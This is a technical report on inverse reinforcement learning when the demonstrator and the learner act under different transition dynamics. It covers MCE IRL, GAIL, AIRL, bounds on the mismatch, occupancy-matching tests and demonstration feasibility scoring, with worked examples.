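# Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator and the learner act under different dynamics

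## The problem: a reward learned from someone who acts in a different environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, from recordings of someone who already acts well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. People try to infer the reward instead because it is hard to write down for many tasks. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million recorded trips, and the routes they recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on a global measure of route quality.

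Almost all IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrations come from the environment in which the learner will act. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and give the example of an autonomous car that learns from driving recorded on another car with different technical characteristics.

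In a very small version of that example, a driver shows how to pull into a parking bay. Pushing the gear lever up engages a forward gear in the driver's car but reverse in the learner's. The recordings contain many cases of "lever up at the entrance to the bay", and a learner that copies this action backs into the street. The aim, a car standing in the bay, is the same for both cars. IRL is meant to recover this aim, and the question is how well that works when the driver and the learner sit in different cars.

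### States, policies, occupancies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and transition dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the car, the state might be position and speed, and the action a setting of lever, pedals and wheel. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, so a reward earned later counts for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible return.

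Much of IRL works with a summary of where a policy spends its time. The state occupancy is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi, T),$$

the discounted share of time in state $s$. The state-action occupancy $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)$ also counts the actions. For a reward that depends only on the state, the return equals $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,r(s)$. Two policies with the same state occupancy therefore earn the same return under every such reward, including the unknown true one. That fact is the reason for matching occupancies at all.

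Occupancy depends on the dynamics by definition, so the same policy has a different occupancy in the driver's car than in the learner's. Let $T_E$ be the dynamics of the expert, the demonstrator who is assumed to act well for the true reward, and let $T_L$ be the dynamics of the learner, which must act without being told that reward. A dynamics mismatch means that $T_E \neq T_L$ while the true reward is the same for both. In the setting of Viano and colleagues, the learner can act in its own environment, but its only information about $T_E$ comes from the expert's occupancy.

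### Maximum causal entropy IRL

Demonstrations never determine a unique reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL), which Brian Ziebart and co-workers introduced, finds the most random policy that reproduces the expert's statistics, then chooses the reward for which that policy is the best response. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a compact derivation, which goes as follows when the statistic is the state occupancy.

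The randomness of a policy is its causal entropy,

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximize $H(\pi)$ subject to $\rho_\pi(s) = \rho_E(s)$ for every state $s$. The entropy covers only the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time. This matters more than it seems to. The ordinary entropy of whole trajectories also contains the randomness of the environment, and a model built on it treats luck as something the agent can buy. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a safe path that always reaches a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. Under the trajectory version, the lucky outcome of the shortcut costs the agent only $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the model predicts that an agent with a small enough discount factor takes the shortcut. Its true expected return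 is always worse.

To solve the constrained problem, attach a multiplier $\theta(s)$ to each constraint:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \theta(s)\,\big(\rho_\pi(s) - \rho_E(s)\big).$$

Hold $\theta$ fixed and look for the best $\pi$. The term with $\rho_E$ is then a constant. What remains is the entropy of the policy plus its return under the reward $r_\theta(s) = \theta(s)$. So the multipliers, which entered as penalties for failing to match the expert, play exactly the part of a reward, and the inner problem is reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. Its solution is the soft-optimal policy, which satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

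$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

$V$ is the value of a state and $Q$ is the value of taking an action there. Ordinary dynamic programming sets $V$ to the maximum of $Q$ over actions. The equations here replace that maximum with a softened one, the log of a sum of exponentials, and an action's probability grows exponentially with its $Q$. For $\gamma < 1$, applying the equations repeatedly converges to a unique solution. Rawat and Rust show that economists who model sequences of human choices had already arrived at closely related equations. The economists assume that a person optimizes perfectly but has random tastes the researcher cannot see, and they derive the same choice probabilities.

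It remains to find $\theta$. The gradient of the outer problem is the learner's occupancy minus the expert's,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta(s)}\,\max_\pi \Lambda(\pi,\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\rho_\pi(s) - \rho_E(s)\big),$$

and the outer problem is a minimization, so each step goes against it. A state that the expert visits more than the current learner gets a higher reward, and a state that the learner visits too often gets a lower one. The algorithm alternates between solving the soft Bellman equations and taking one such step until the occupancies agree.

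In the parking example, suppose that each episode consists of one lever movement, that the expert ends up in the bay 95 times in 100, that the street has reward 0 and that $\gamma = 0.9$. If the bay's reward $\theta$ also starts at 0, the soft-optimal learner moves the lever up half the time, and the gradient for the bay is $0.9 \times (0.50 - 0.95) = -0.405$. The bay's reward therefore rises, and the learner reaches the bay more often, until $0.9\,\theta = \log(0.95/0.05)$, which gives $\theta \approx 3.27$. In the car with the other gearbox, the soft Bellman equations with this reward and $T_L$ give a probability of 95 per cent to the lever-down action, which takes the car into the bay.

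The argument does not require a separate reward for each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the constraint is on expected feature totals and the weights are the multipliers. Gleave and Toyer also derive the same gradient by maximum likelihood, looking for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. This derivation allows the reward to be a neural network. The maximum-entropy justification does not apply in that case, but they report that the approach seems to work well in practice.

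The algorithm uses the dynamics $T$ both in the soft Bellman equations and in computing the learner's occupancy, while the expert's occupancy always depends on $T_E$. If the expert and learner share the same $T$, the expert's own policy satisfies the matching constraint, so a solution exists. If their dynamics differ, the engineer can run the loop with either $T_E$ or $T_L$. Running it with $T_E$ and then planning with the learned reward under $T_L$ requires a model of the expert's environment, which the engineer must usually estimate, with some error. Running it with $T_L$ requires no such model, but the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's occupancy, and its performance can suffer by an amount that grows with the distance between the two dynamics.

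The likelihood derivation has the same dependence, though it is harder to see. At one step, Gleave and Toyer replace an average over the model's next states with the next states in the data, which they note is valid if the demonstrator acts in the same MDP. Otherwise, the two derivations give different gradients, and matching occupancies is no longer equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions.

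### Adversarial reward learning

Solving the soft Bellman equations exactly requires a list of all states and a known $T$, so the exact method can't be used for most robots. Adversarial reward learning instead trains a classifier, the discriminator, to separate expert data from learner data, and uses its output as the learner's reward. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

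Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached it through a result about IRL itself. If one places no restriction or penalty on the reward, then running IRL and afterwards running reinforcement learning on its output yields a policy whose state-action occupancy $\rho(s,a)$ equals the expert's exactly. The reward is only an intermediate product on the way to a match, so one may as well pursue the match directly. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$ with values between 0 and 1 and a policy $\pi$ on the objective

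$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where the second expectation runs over the expert's data and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy. $D$ is high on pairs that look like the learner's. The training alternates between improving $D$ on fresh learner data and updating the policy with $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost, which pushes the learner toward pairs that the classifier takes for the expert's. For a given policy the best discriminator is $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$, and with this $D$ the first two terms measure, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a distance that is zero only when they coincide.

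Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while GAIL equalled the expert at every dataset size. Cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on an arm-reaching task. GAIL also has to interact with the environment, and it needed about as many samples as training the expert from the true reward had taken. In all of these tests, the expert and the learner acted in the same environment.

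GAIL leaves no usable reward behind. Once the learner has matched the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair, and a constant says nothing about what to do in another car. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave the discriminator a particular shape. In their method, AIRL,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)},$$

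where $f$ is a learned function and $\pi(a|s)$ is the learner's own action probability, which one can simply compute and fill in. (The convention is the reverse of GAIL's: here $D$ is high on expert data. Mixing the two up flips the sign of the reward.) The policy trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $D/(1-D) = \exp(f)/\pi$, this equals $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$, which is a reward $f$ plus the entropy bonus of MCE IRL. When training has converged, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now that implies $f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s)$, so $f$ still holds information after the classifier has run out of it.

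The converged $f$ is a valid reward under $T_E$, but it amounts to a copy of the expert's actions, which is the wrong information for a new environment. In the parking example, $f$ is $\log 0.95 \approx -0.05$ for lever up and $\log 0.05 \approx -3.0$ for lever down. A learner that optimizes this $f$ in the car with the other gearbox pushes the lever up 95 per cent of the time and ends up in the street.

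This problem is called potential shaping. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of states, does not change the best policy, because the added terms cancel over a trajectory except at the ends. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations whether the reward includes such a term. The term is harmless under any dynamics if the reward depends on the state that actually follows. But if the reward depends only on $(s,a)$, the next state has to be filled in from a particular $T$. For deterministic dynamics, the term becomes $\gamma\Phi(T_E(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$, and these terms no longer cancel when the learner acts under $T_L$.

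Fu and colleagues split the learned function into two parts, $f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, so that $h$ can absorb the shaping and $g$ can be used as the reward. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant when the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics satisfy a technical condition on how states connect. They also prove that a learned reward that gives the right policy under every possible dynamics must depend only on the state. These conditions are strong, and a true reward with a term for fuel or effort violates the requirement that it depend only on the state.

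In AIRL's transfer experiments, the reward is learned in one environment, and the environment changes only afterwards. A mismatch during reward learning is harder to handle, because the discriminator is trained on expert data from $T_E$ and learner data from $T_L$. It can then tell the two apart by differences that the learner cannot remove, such as the choice of lever position. This is one reason to use discriminators that take only states as input.

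### Why a reward might carry over when actions do not

A policy is suited to particular dynamics and goes out of date when they change, but the reward may stay the same. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert behaves that way, and they expect the second to generalize better when the dynamics change. Economists rely on the same idea when they study people. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars is among the highest in the world and has varied too little for past data to show directly what a lower tax would do. The researchers inferred car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on states, because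 how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a reward for that action should not be carried over to different dynamics.

Whether a learned reward transfers to new dynamics depends partly on identifiability. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy stays tied to its training dynamics, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer. But demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine the reward, and the undetermined part may matter under $T_L$. Transfer also assumes that the expert and the learner should have the same goal, which no algorithm can check from the demonstrations alone. For example, the learner should not inherit the reward of a driver who avoids the clutch because of a bad knee.

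### How the two environments can differ

In the mildest case, the states and actions are the same and only the transitions differ. For example, both cars have the same lever and pedals, but one is heavier, has worn tyres, or has the other gearbox. The pair $T_E$, $T_L$ describes this case completely, and most of the theory is about it.

A second difficulty arises when the learner cannot take the expert's actions. A person moves an arm with muscles and a robot with motors, and no robot command corresponds to "contract the biceps". The recorded actions are then useless even as hints, and one can compare only the states that the expert and the learner reach. Even that comparison can fail. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings without actions, notes that where torque limits or friction in the robot's actuators differ from the dynamics of human muscle, the robot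 may have no action that takes it from a shared state to the same next state as the person.

The state spaces may also differ. A five-fingered hand has configurations that a two-finger gripper lacks, and a video records pixels rather than the robot's joint angles. An equation such as $\rho_\pi(s) = \rho_E(s)$ then has no meaning without a map between the two state spaces or a set of common features, such as the position of the object in the hand.

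Real cases can fit more than one of these categories, depending on how actions are described. A robot with weaker motors has the same action space as a stronger robot if actions are written as commands, but a smaller one if they are written as torques. The engineer's choice of description determines which algorithms apply.

The options for handling a mismatch also depend on what is available besides the demonstrations. As Villin and colleagues point out, a robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of the objects on its table, while each further demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Someone who has only old videos can neither change the environment nor collect more demonstrations. More than one of the situations below may hold at once.

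| What the practitioner has | For example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's states without its actions | Video of a person parking | Matching state occupancies and leaving the learner to find its own actions |
| A bound on the mismatch | Known tolerances on mass and friction | Training against the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set, a set of dynamics around a known one |
| An adjustable simulator | A driving simulator with variable road conditions | Dynamics randomization: drawing new physical parameters throughout training so that the result fits no single environment |
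| Samples of transitions from both environments | Logs of everyday driving in both cars | Estimating how much likelier each transition is in one environment than in the other, and correcting the reward by that ratio |
| Demonstrations from several environments | One task shown with objects of different mass | Fitting a single reward to all of them, which removes some of the ambiguity that one environment leaves |

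## Measuring the mismatch and checking whether the demonstrations can be matched

Before choosing a method, an engineer needs to check separately how different the two environments are and whether the learner could reproduce what the expert did, because the size of the difference doesn't determine whether a match is possible. The two gearboxes in the parking example differ as much as two environments can, yet the learner reaches the bay as often as the expert by pushing the lever the other way. A much smaller difference, such as slightly worse brakes, can make the expert's behaviour impossible for the learner to reproduce.

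### The distance between two environments

Viano and colleagues measure the mismatch with the dynamics distance,

$$d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_L,T_E) = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T_L(s'|s,a)-T_E(s'|s,a)\big|.$$

For each state and action, we add up the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities. The distance is the largest of these sums. It is 0 when the environments are identical and reaches its maximum of 2 when some action leads to entirely different next states. Suppose braking stops a car at a line 90 per cent of the time on a dry road and 60 per cent on a wet one, and the car otherwise overshoots. The sum for this state and action is $|0.9-0.6| + |0.1-0.4| = 0.6$.

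Because the measure takes a maximum over states, one rare state can determine its value, even if neither agent ever goes there. The measure also works poorly in deterministic environments. If the same command moves two robots' hands to points a millimetre apart, the distance is 2 because the next states are different, the same as if the hands had moved in opposite directions. The measure suits environments with a modest number of states and some randomness, or models that divide a continuous space into cells.

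Estimating the distance from logged transitions also tends to overestimate it. For example, if an action leads to either of two next states with equal probability in two identical environments, and the probabilities are estimated from 100 samples in each, the estimated distance averages about 0.11, although the true distance is 0. The largest of a thousand such estimates is likely to exceed 0.4.

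### What a given distance can cost

Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that MCE IRL returns when the expert acts in the learner's own environment, and $\pi_2$ the policy that it returns when the expert acts under $T_E$. Write $V_L^{\pi}$ for the return of a policy under $T_L$ and the true reward, and $|R|_{\max}$ for the largest absolute value of that reward. Theorem 1 of Viano and colleagues is

$$\big|V_L^{\pi_1}-V_L^{\pi_2}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d_{\mathrm{dyn}}(T_L,T_E).$$

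The first step of the proof expresses the gap between the returns of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ without reference to the learner. With a state-only reward, policies with equal state occupancies have equal returns, even under different dynamics. Since $\pi_1$ matches an optimal expert under $T_L$, its return is $V_L^*$, the best possible under $T_L$. Since $\pi_2$ matches an optimal expert under $T_E$, its return is $V_E^*$, the best possible under $T_E$. The gap is therefore $|V_L^* - V_E^*|$.

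One step of the Bellman equation then bounds this difference. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two optimal value functions at any state. After one step the values can differ because the same next state is worth a different amount in the two environments, which contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. They can also differ because the next states have different probabilities. No state is worth more than $|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so this contributes at most $\gamma\, d_{\mathrm{dyn}}\,|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

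$$\Delta \;\le\; \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,d_{\mathrm{dyn}},$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the theorem.

The first half of the argument works only if the learner matches the expert exactly. A learner that does so earns $V_E^*$ under $T_L$, which can't be more than $V_L^*$, so an exact match is possible only if the expert's best return is no higher than the learner's. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when an expert has better equipment and earns more than the learner ever could.

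Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment has to be. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a distance of at most $1/90$, or about 0.011. For an action with two possible outcomes, each simulated probability must therefore be within about half a percentage point of the true one.

The guarantee gets much weaker if the expert is soft-optimal, because such an expert changes its action probabilities whenever the dynamics change. The bound then has a second term,

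$$\frac{2\,\kappa\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{dyn}}},\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\gamma\max\{R_{\max}+\log|A|,\;-\log|A|-R_{\min}\}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa$ is about 1.23, and at a distance of 0.2 the extra term is about 1,100. Returns in this setting lie between −10 and 10, so no two of them can differ by more than 20. The bound only starts to carry information when the distance falls below about 0.00007. Anyone who models a human demonstrator as soft-optimal gets no usable guarantee from it.

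### A learner that copies the expert's failures

Viano and colleagues also give a three-state example. Every episode starts in $s_0$, which has reward 0. State $s_1$ has reward 1, $s_2$ has reward −1, and an agent that enters either one stays there. In the learner's environment, action $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$ and $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$. In the expert's environment, $a_1$ sometimes fails and leads to $s_2$. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the distance is $|1-0.9|+|0-0.1| = 0.2$.

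With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering $s_1$ is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ and entering $s_2$ is worth −9. The expert always chooses $a_1$ and earns $0.9\times 9 - 0.1\times 9 = 7.2$. Its state occupancy is 0.1 for $s_0$, 0.81 for $s_1$ and 0.09 for $s_2$. The learner could earn 9 by always choosing $a_1$. But to match the expert's occupancy, it has to enter $s_2$ one time in ten, and since its own $a_1$ never fails, it can only do so by choosing $a_2$. It then earns 7.2, a loss of 1.8. A record of states doesn't show that the expert entered $s_2$ by accident.

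The reward that MCE IRL learns here is better than the policy. For the learner to choose $a_1$ nine times out of ten, the soft Bellman equations require $9\,(\theta(s_1)-\theta(s_2)) = \log 9$, so $s_1$ gets a reward about 0.24 higher than $s_2$. A learner that maximized this reward without the entropy bonus would always choose $a_1$ and earn the full 9. Dropping the entropy bonus after training isn't always safe, though. If the expert's $a_1$ failed 60 per cent of the time, it would still be the expert's best action, but the expert would end up in $s_2$ more often than in $s_1$, and MCE IRL would give $s_2$ the higher reward. The maximizing learner would then go to $s_2$ every time and earn −9, while the expert earned −1.8. Viano and colleagues' remedy, training against the worst of a set of possible dynamics, removes the loss in the original example if the engineer picks the right size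 for the set.

For a distance of 0.2, Theorem 1 gives a bound of $0.9\times 0.2/0.01 = 18$, ten times the actual loss. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and cite this example. The loss in the example is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d_{\mathrm{dyn}}$, which is linear in the distance, as the bound is. But the bound has an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the example doesn't show that the bound's constant is right.

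A better justification comes from work on a related problem. The simulation lemma bounds how much the return of a single policy can change between two environments, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version of it. It also covers the gap in Theorem 1, because the best returns in two environments can't differ by more than the return of some single policy does. Their proof follows the overlap between the state distributions in the two environments. At each step, at least a fraction $1-d_{\mathrm{dyn}}/2$ of the existing overlap survives, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-d_{\mathrm{dyn}}/2)^t$ is left. For rewards between −1 and 1 this gives a largest possible difference of

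$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-d_{\mathrm{dyn}}/2)}.$$

The older proofs, like that of Theorem 1, add the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is the best linear approximation to the new one when the mismatch is close to zero. The constant in Theorem 1 is therefore right for tiny mismatches and too pessimistic for larger ones. The table compares the quantities for a distance of 0.2 and rewards between −1 and 1.

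| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the three-state example | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Exact worst case | 9.5 | 182 |
| Bound of Theorem 1 | 18 | 1,980 |
| Largest difference between any two returns | 20 | 200 |

Lobel and Parr reach the worst case with two environments. In the first, an agent in the good state stays there forever. In the second, it slips into the bad state with probability $d_{\mathrm{dyn}}/2$ at every step. The same loss can occur in IRL if the expert acts in the second environment, the learner acts in the first, and both have a second action that moves them to the bad state at once. The learner then matches the expert by choosing this action 10 per cent of the time, at every step, and earns about 0.5 instead of 10. In the three-state example the expert takes its risk only once, so the loss is correspondingly smaller. For a real task, an engineer can likewise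 ask whether the difference between the machines matters at one moment, such as a single grasp, or continually, as with a tyre that grips badly throughout the drive.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in a simulator's predicted value into a response error, from wrong outcomes in the states actually visited, and a state-displacement error, from simulated states drifting away from the real ones. If the reward depends only on the state and is the same in both environments, only the state-displacement error remains. Let $e_t$ be the L1 distance between the two state distributions after $t$ steps of the same policy. The policy's return then differs between the two environments by at most $|R|_{\max}\sum_t\gamma^t e_t$. In the three-state example, $e_t$ is 0 at the start and 0.2 from then on, and the sum is 1.8. Someone who can run a policy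 in both environments can estimate $e_t$ from the recorded states. This avoids the distortion of taking a maximum over states that are never visited. However, the estimate covers only the policies that were run, and an engineer with only old recordings can't run any policy in the expert's environment.

### Which occupancies the learner can reproduce

Viano and colleagues show that state-action occupancies are the wrong target under a dynamics mismatch. If the learner matches $\rho_E(s,a)$ for every state and action, then summing over actions shows that it also matches $\rho_E(s)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $\pi_L(a|s) = \pi_E(a|s)$ in every state the expert visits. The learner therefore has to copy the expert's policy, but the same policy generally leads to different states under different dynamics. They conclude that matching is impossible, which is slightly too strong, because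 copying the policy still works if the dynamics differ only for actions that the expert never takes.

Matching only the state occupancies is always possible if, in every state the expert visits, some mixture of the learner's actions gives the same next-state probabilities as the expert's behaviour. The learner then reproduces the expert's transitions as well as its states. This condition can fail at every step even when the task is easy. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, describe an expert that crosses a grid along the diagonal and a learner that can move only horizontally and vertically. The learner can't reproduce any of the expert's transitions, and it can't match the state occupancy exactly because it has to pass through cells next to the diagonal. It still reaches the same corner by nearly the same route.

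Viano and colleagues' Theorem 2 is a test for whether an exact match of state occupancies exists. It treats the learner's action probabilities as unknowns. They have to satisfy two equations for each state: a flow equation, by which the learner arrives in the state as often as the expert was there, and a normalization equation, by which the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\rho_E(s) - (1-\gamma)P_0(s) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho_E(s')\,\pi(a'|s')\,T_L(s|s',a'),\qquad \sum_a\pi(a|s)=1,$$

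where $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. With the coefficients in a matrix $M$ and the known numbers in a vector $v$, the equations read $M\pi = v$. According to the theorem, a matching policy exists exactly when $M$ has the same rank, or number of independent rows, as $M$ with $v$ attached as an extra column. That is the textbook condition for a set of linear equations to have a solution.

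The condition isn't sufficient, because the solution may contain negative "probabilities". The following counterexample is this report's own calculation. The learner has two actions in the starting state, which reach a goal with probability 0.6 and 0.5 and otherwise end in a failure state. The expert, with better equipment, reached the goal with probability 0.9. If the learner chooses its actions with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the equations for the starting state amount to

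$$0.6x+0.5y=0.9,\qquad x+y=1.$$

The equations have only one solution, $x = 4$ and $y = -3$. The rank test passes because a solution exists, but no learner policy reaches the goal more than 60 per cent of the time.

The same check turned up two smaller faults. First, the matrix printed with the theorem lacks the factor $\gamma$ that appears in the flow equation. Without it, the two sides of the flow equations sum to 1 and $\gamma$, so the test fails whenever $\gamma<1$. Second, Viano and colleagues offer full rank of $M$ as a simple sufficient condition, but it can never hold. With $\gamma$ restored, the flow rows always add up to a weighted sum of the normalization rows, so the rows are never independent. Only one direction of the theorem survives, namely that if the corrected rank test fails, no policy matches.

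A linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, gives the correct test. Its unknowns are the learner's state-action occupancies $\mu(s,a)$. As *Learning from Observation* sets out, non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations are always the occupancies of exactly one policy, $\pi(a|s) = \mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. So one looks for the occupancy closest to the expert's:

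$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\sum_s\Big|\sum_a\mu(s,a)-\rho_E(s)\Big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)P_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T_L(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\ \text{ for all } s.$$

One extra variable for each state turns the absolute values into linear constraints. The minimum, $\delta$, is zero exactly when some policy matches the demonstrations. Whatever the true reward is, the closest policy's return differs from the expert's by at most $|R|_{\max}\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the counterexample with $\gamma = 0.9$, the closest policy always chooses the better action, and $\delta = 0.27+0.27 = 0.54$. If the goal has reward 1 and the failure state −1, the expert's return is 7.2 and the learner's is 1.8, so the difference of 5.4 equals the bound.

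With real demonstrations, $\delta$ will hardly ever be zero, since $\rho_E$ is estimated from a finite number of recordings. To judge its size, one can split the recordings in half and compute the distance between the two halves' occupancies. A $\delta$ well above that distance suggests that the learner cannot match the demonstrations. Even without solving the program, the problem may be visible during training. In the counterexample, the learner's occupancy of the goal stays at least 0.27 below the expert's, so every gradient step of MCE IRL raises the goal's reward, which grows without limit.

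A $\delta$ of zero does not mean the learner should match the demonstrations. In the three-state example, $\delta$ is zero, yet the learner loses 1.8 by matching. The test detects experts who can do more than the learner, but it misses experts who can do less, whose limitations the learner would copy.

### Screening single demonstrations

The linear program requires a list of states and a model of $T_L$, which few robots have. It also evaluates all the demonstrations together, but a collection from several machines may include some that the learner can follow and others that it can't. Researchers have developed ways to score each demonstration in such collections separately.

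Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, call a transition from $s$ to $s'$ feasible if the learner has some action that produces it with positive probability. Searching over all actions for every recorded transition would take too long, so they train an inverse dynamics model, a neural network that takes two successive states and returns the action that leads from one to the other. The training data are random trajectories in a simulator of the learner. To score a demonstration, they place the learner in its first state and ask the network, at each step, for the action that would lead from the learner's current state to the demonstration's next one. The learner executes that action. The result is a second trajectory, which the learner has really produced, and $F$ is the average distance between its states and the demonstrated ones.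 The score is

$$w = 1-\frac{F-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},$$

cut off at 1 below $d_{\min}$ and at 0 above $d_{\max}$. The thresholds allow for the network's own mistakes, which accumulate along a trajectory even if the demonstration is feasible. The imitation algorithm then draws its training data more often from demonstrations with high scores.

Cao and Sadigh chose a graded score so that a trajectory the learner can almost follow is not treated like one it cannot come close to following. A filter that used only a yes-or-no result would treat them alike, even if a perfect inverse model identified every transition that no learner action can produce. The method's weak point is the network, because random trajectories may never come near the states that a skilled expert visits, and a high error there could come from either the network or an infeasible demonstration.

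Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, do without the inverse model. They train a policy by reinforcement learning, in the learner's environment, to follow the demonstrations as closely as it can. Each episode starts in the first state of some demonstration, and the reward at each step is minus the distance between the learner's state $s_t$ and the demonstrated state $s_t^d$. They considered starting from arbitrary demonstrated states as well and decided against it, because the learner may be unable to get into some of them. The score of a demonstration is

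$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma_f^{\,t}\,\|s_t-s_t^d\| - C}{\sigma}\right).$$

An early deviation makes all later states deviate too, and the discount $\gamma_f$ keeps it from dominating the sum. $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls. $C$ is usually the highest total reward that any demonstration achieved, so the best one scores exactly 1. With $\sigma = 1$, total deviations of 2 and 5 give scores of 1 and 0.05, and so do total deviations of 102 and 105. The scores rank the demonstrations but don't show whether the learner can match any of them, so the raw deviations are worth checking too.

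Cao and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and swimming robots. They changed gravity, the joint limits, the joint strength or the friction of the feet, and each time took demonstrations from four differently modified robots. Their score gave the highest average return in all four tasks, but over five runs its advantage over the older inverse-dynamics score was not statistically significant for the swimmer (p = 0.116) or the simulated cheetah (p = 0.188). A method that closely follows the demonstrated state sequences without using a score did worse than plain GAIL. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the method also closely following the infeasible demonstrations.

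The researchers deliberately filled the collections behind these results with unsuitable data. In the main swimmer, walker and hopper experiments, 1,000 of the 1,100 demonstrations came from the two demonstrators with less suitable dynamics, a mix chosen so that imitating everything would fail. The benefit is probably smaller in a collection with a few bad recordings. The researchers also used a real robot arm that had to put a book on a shelf with only three of its seven joints, given 5 demonstrations from the three-joint arm and 43 from the full one. The advantage over the older score was clear in that test, with p-values below one in a million for both return and success rate.

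The extra training took about 500,000 simulation steps in the locomotion tasks, compared with 70 million for the imitation itself, and about 5,000 steps for the arm, compared with 26,000. Cao and colleagues call this negligible, but for the arm it is about a fifth of the imitation steps. They also reuse the score when collecting more demonstrations, asking each demonstrator with a probability proportional to the average score of its existing recordings.

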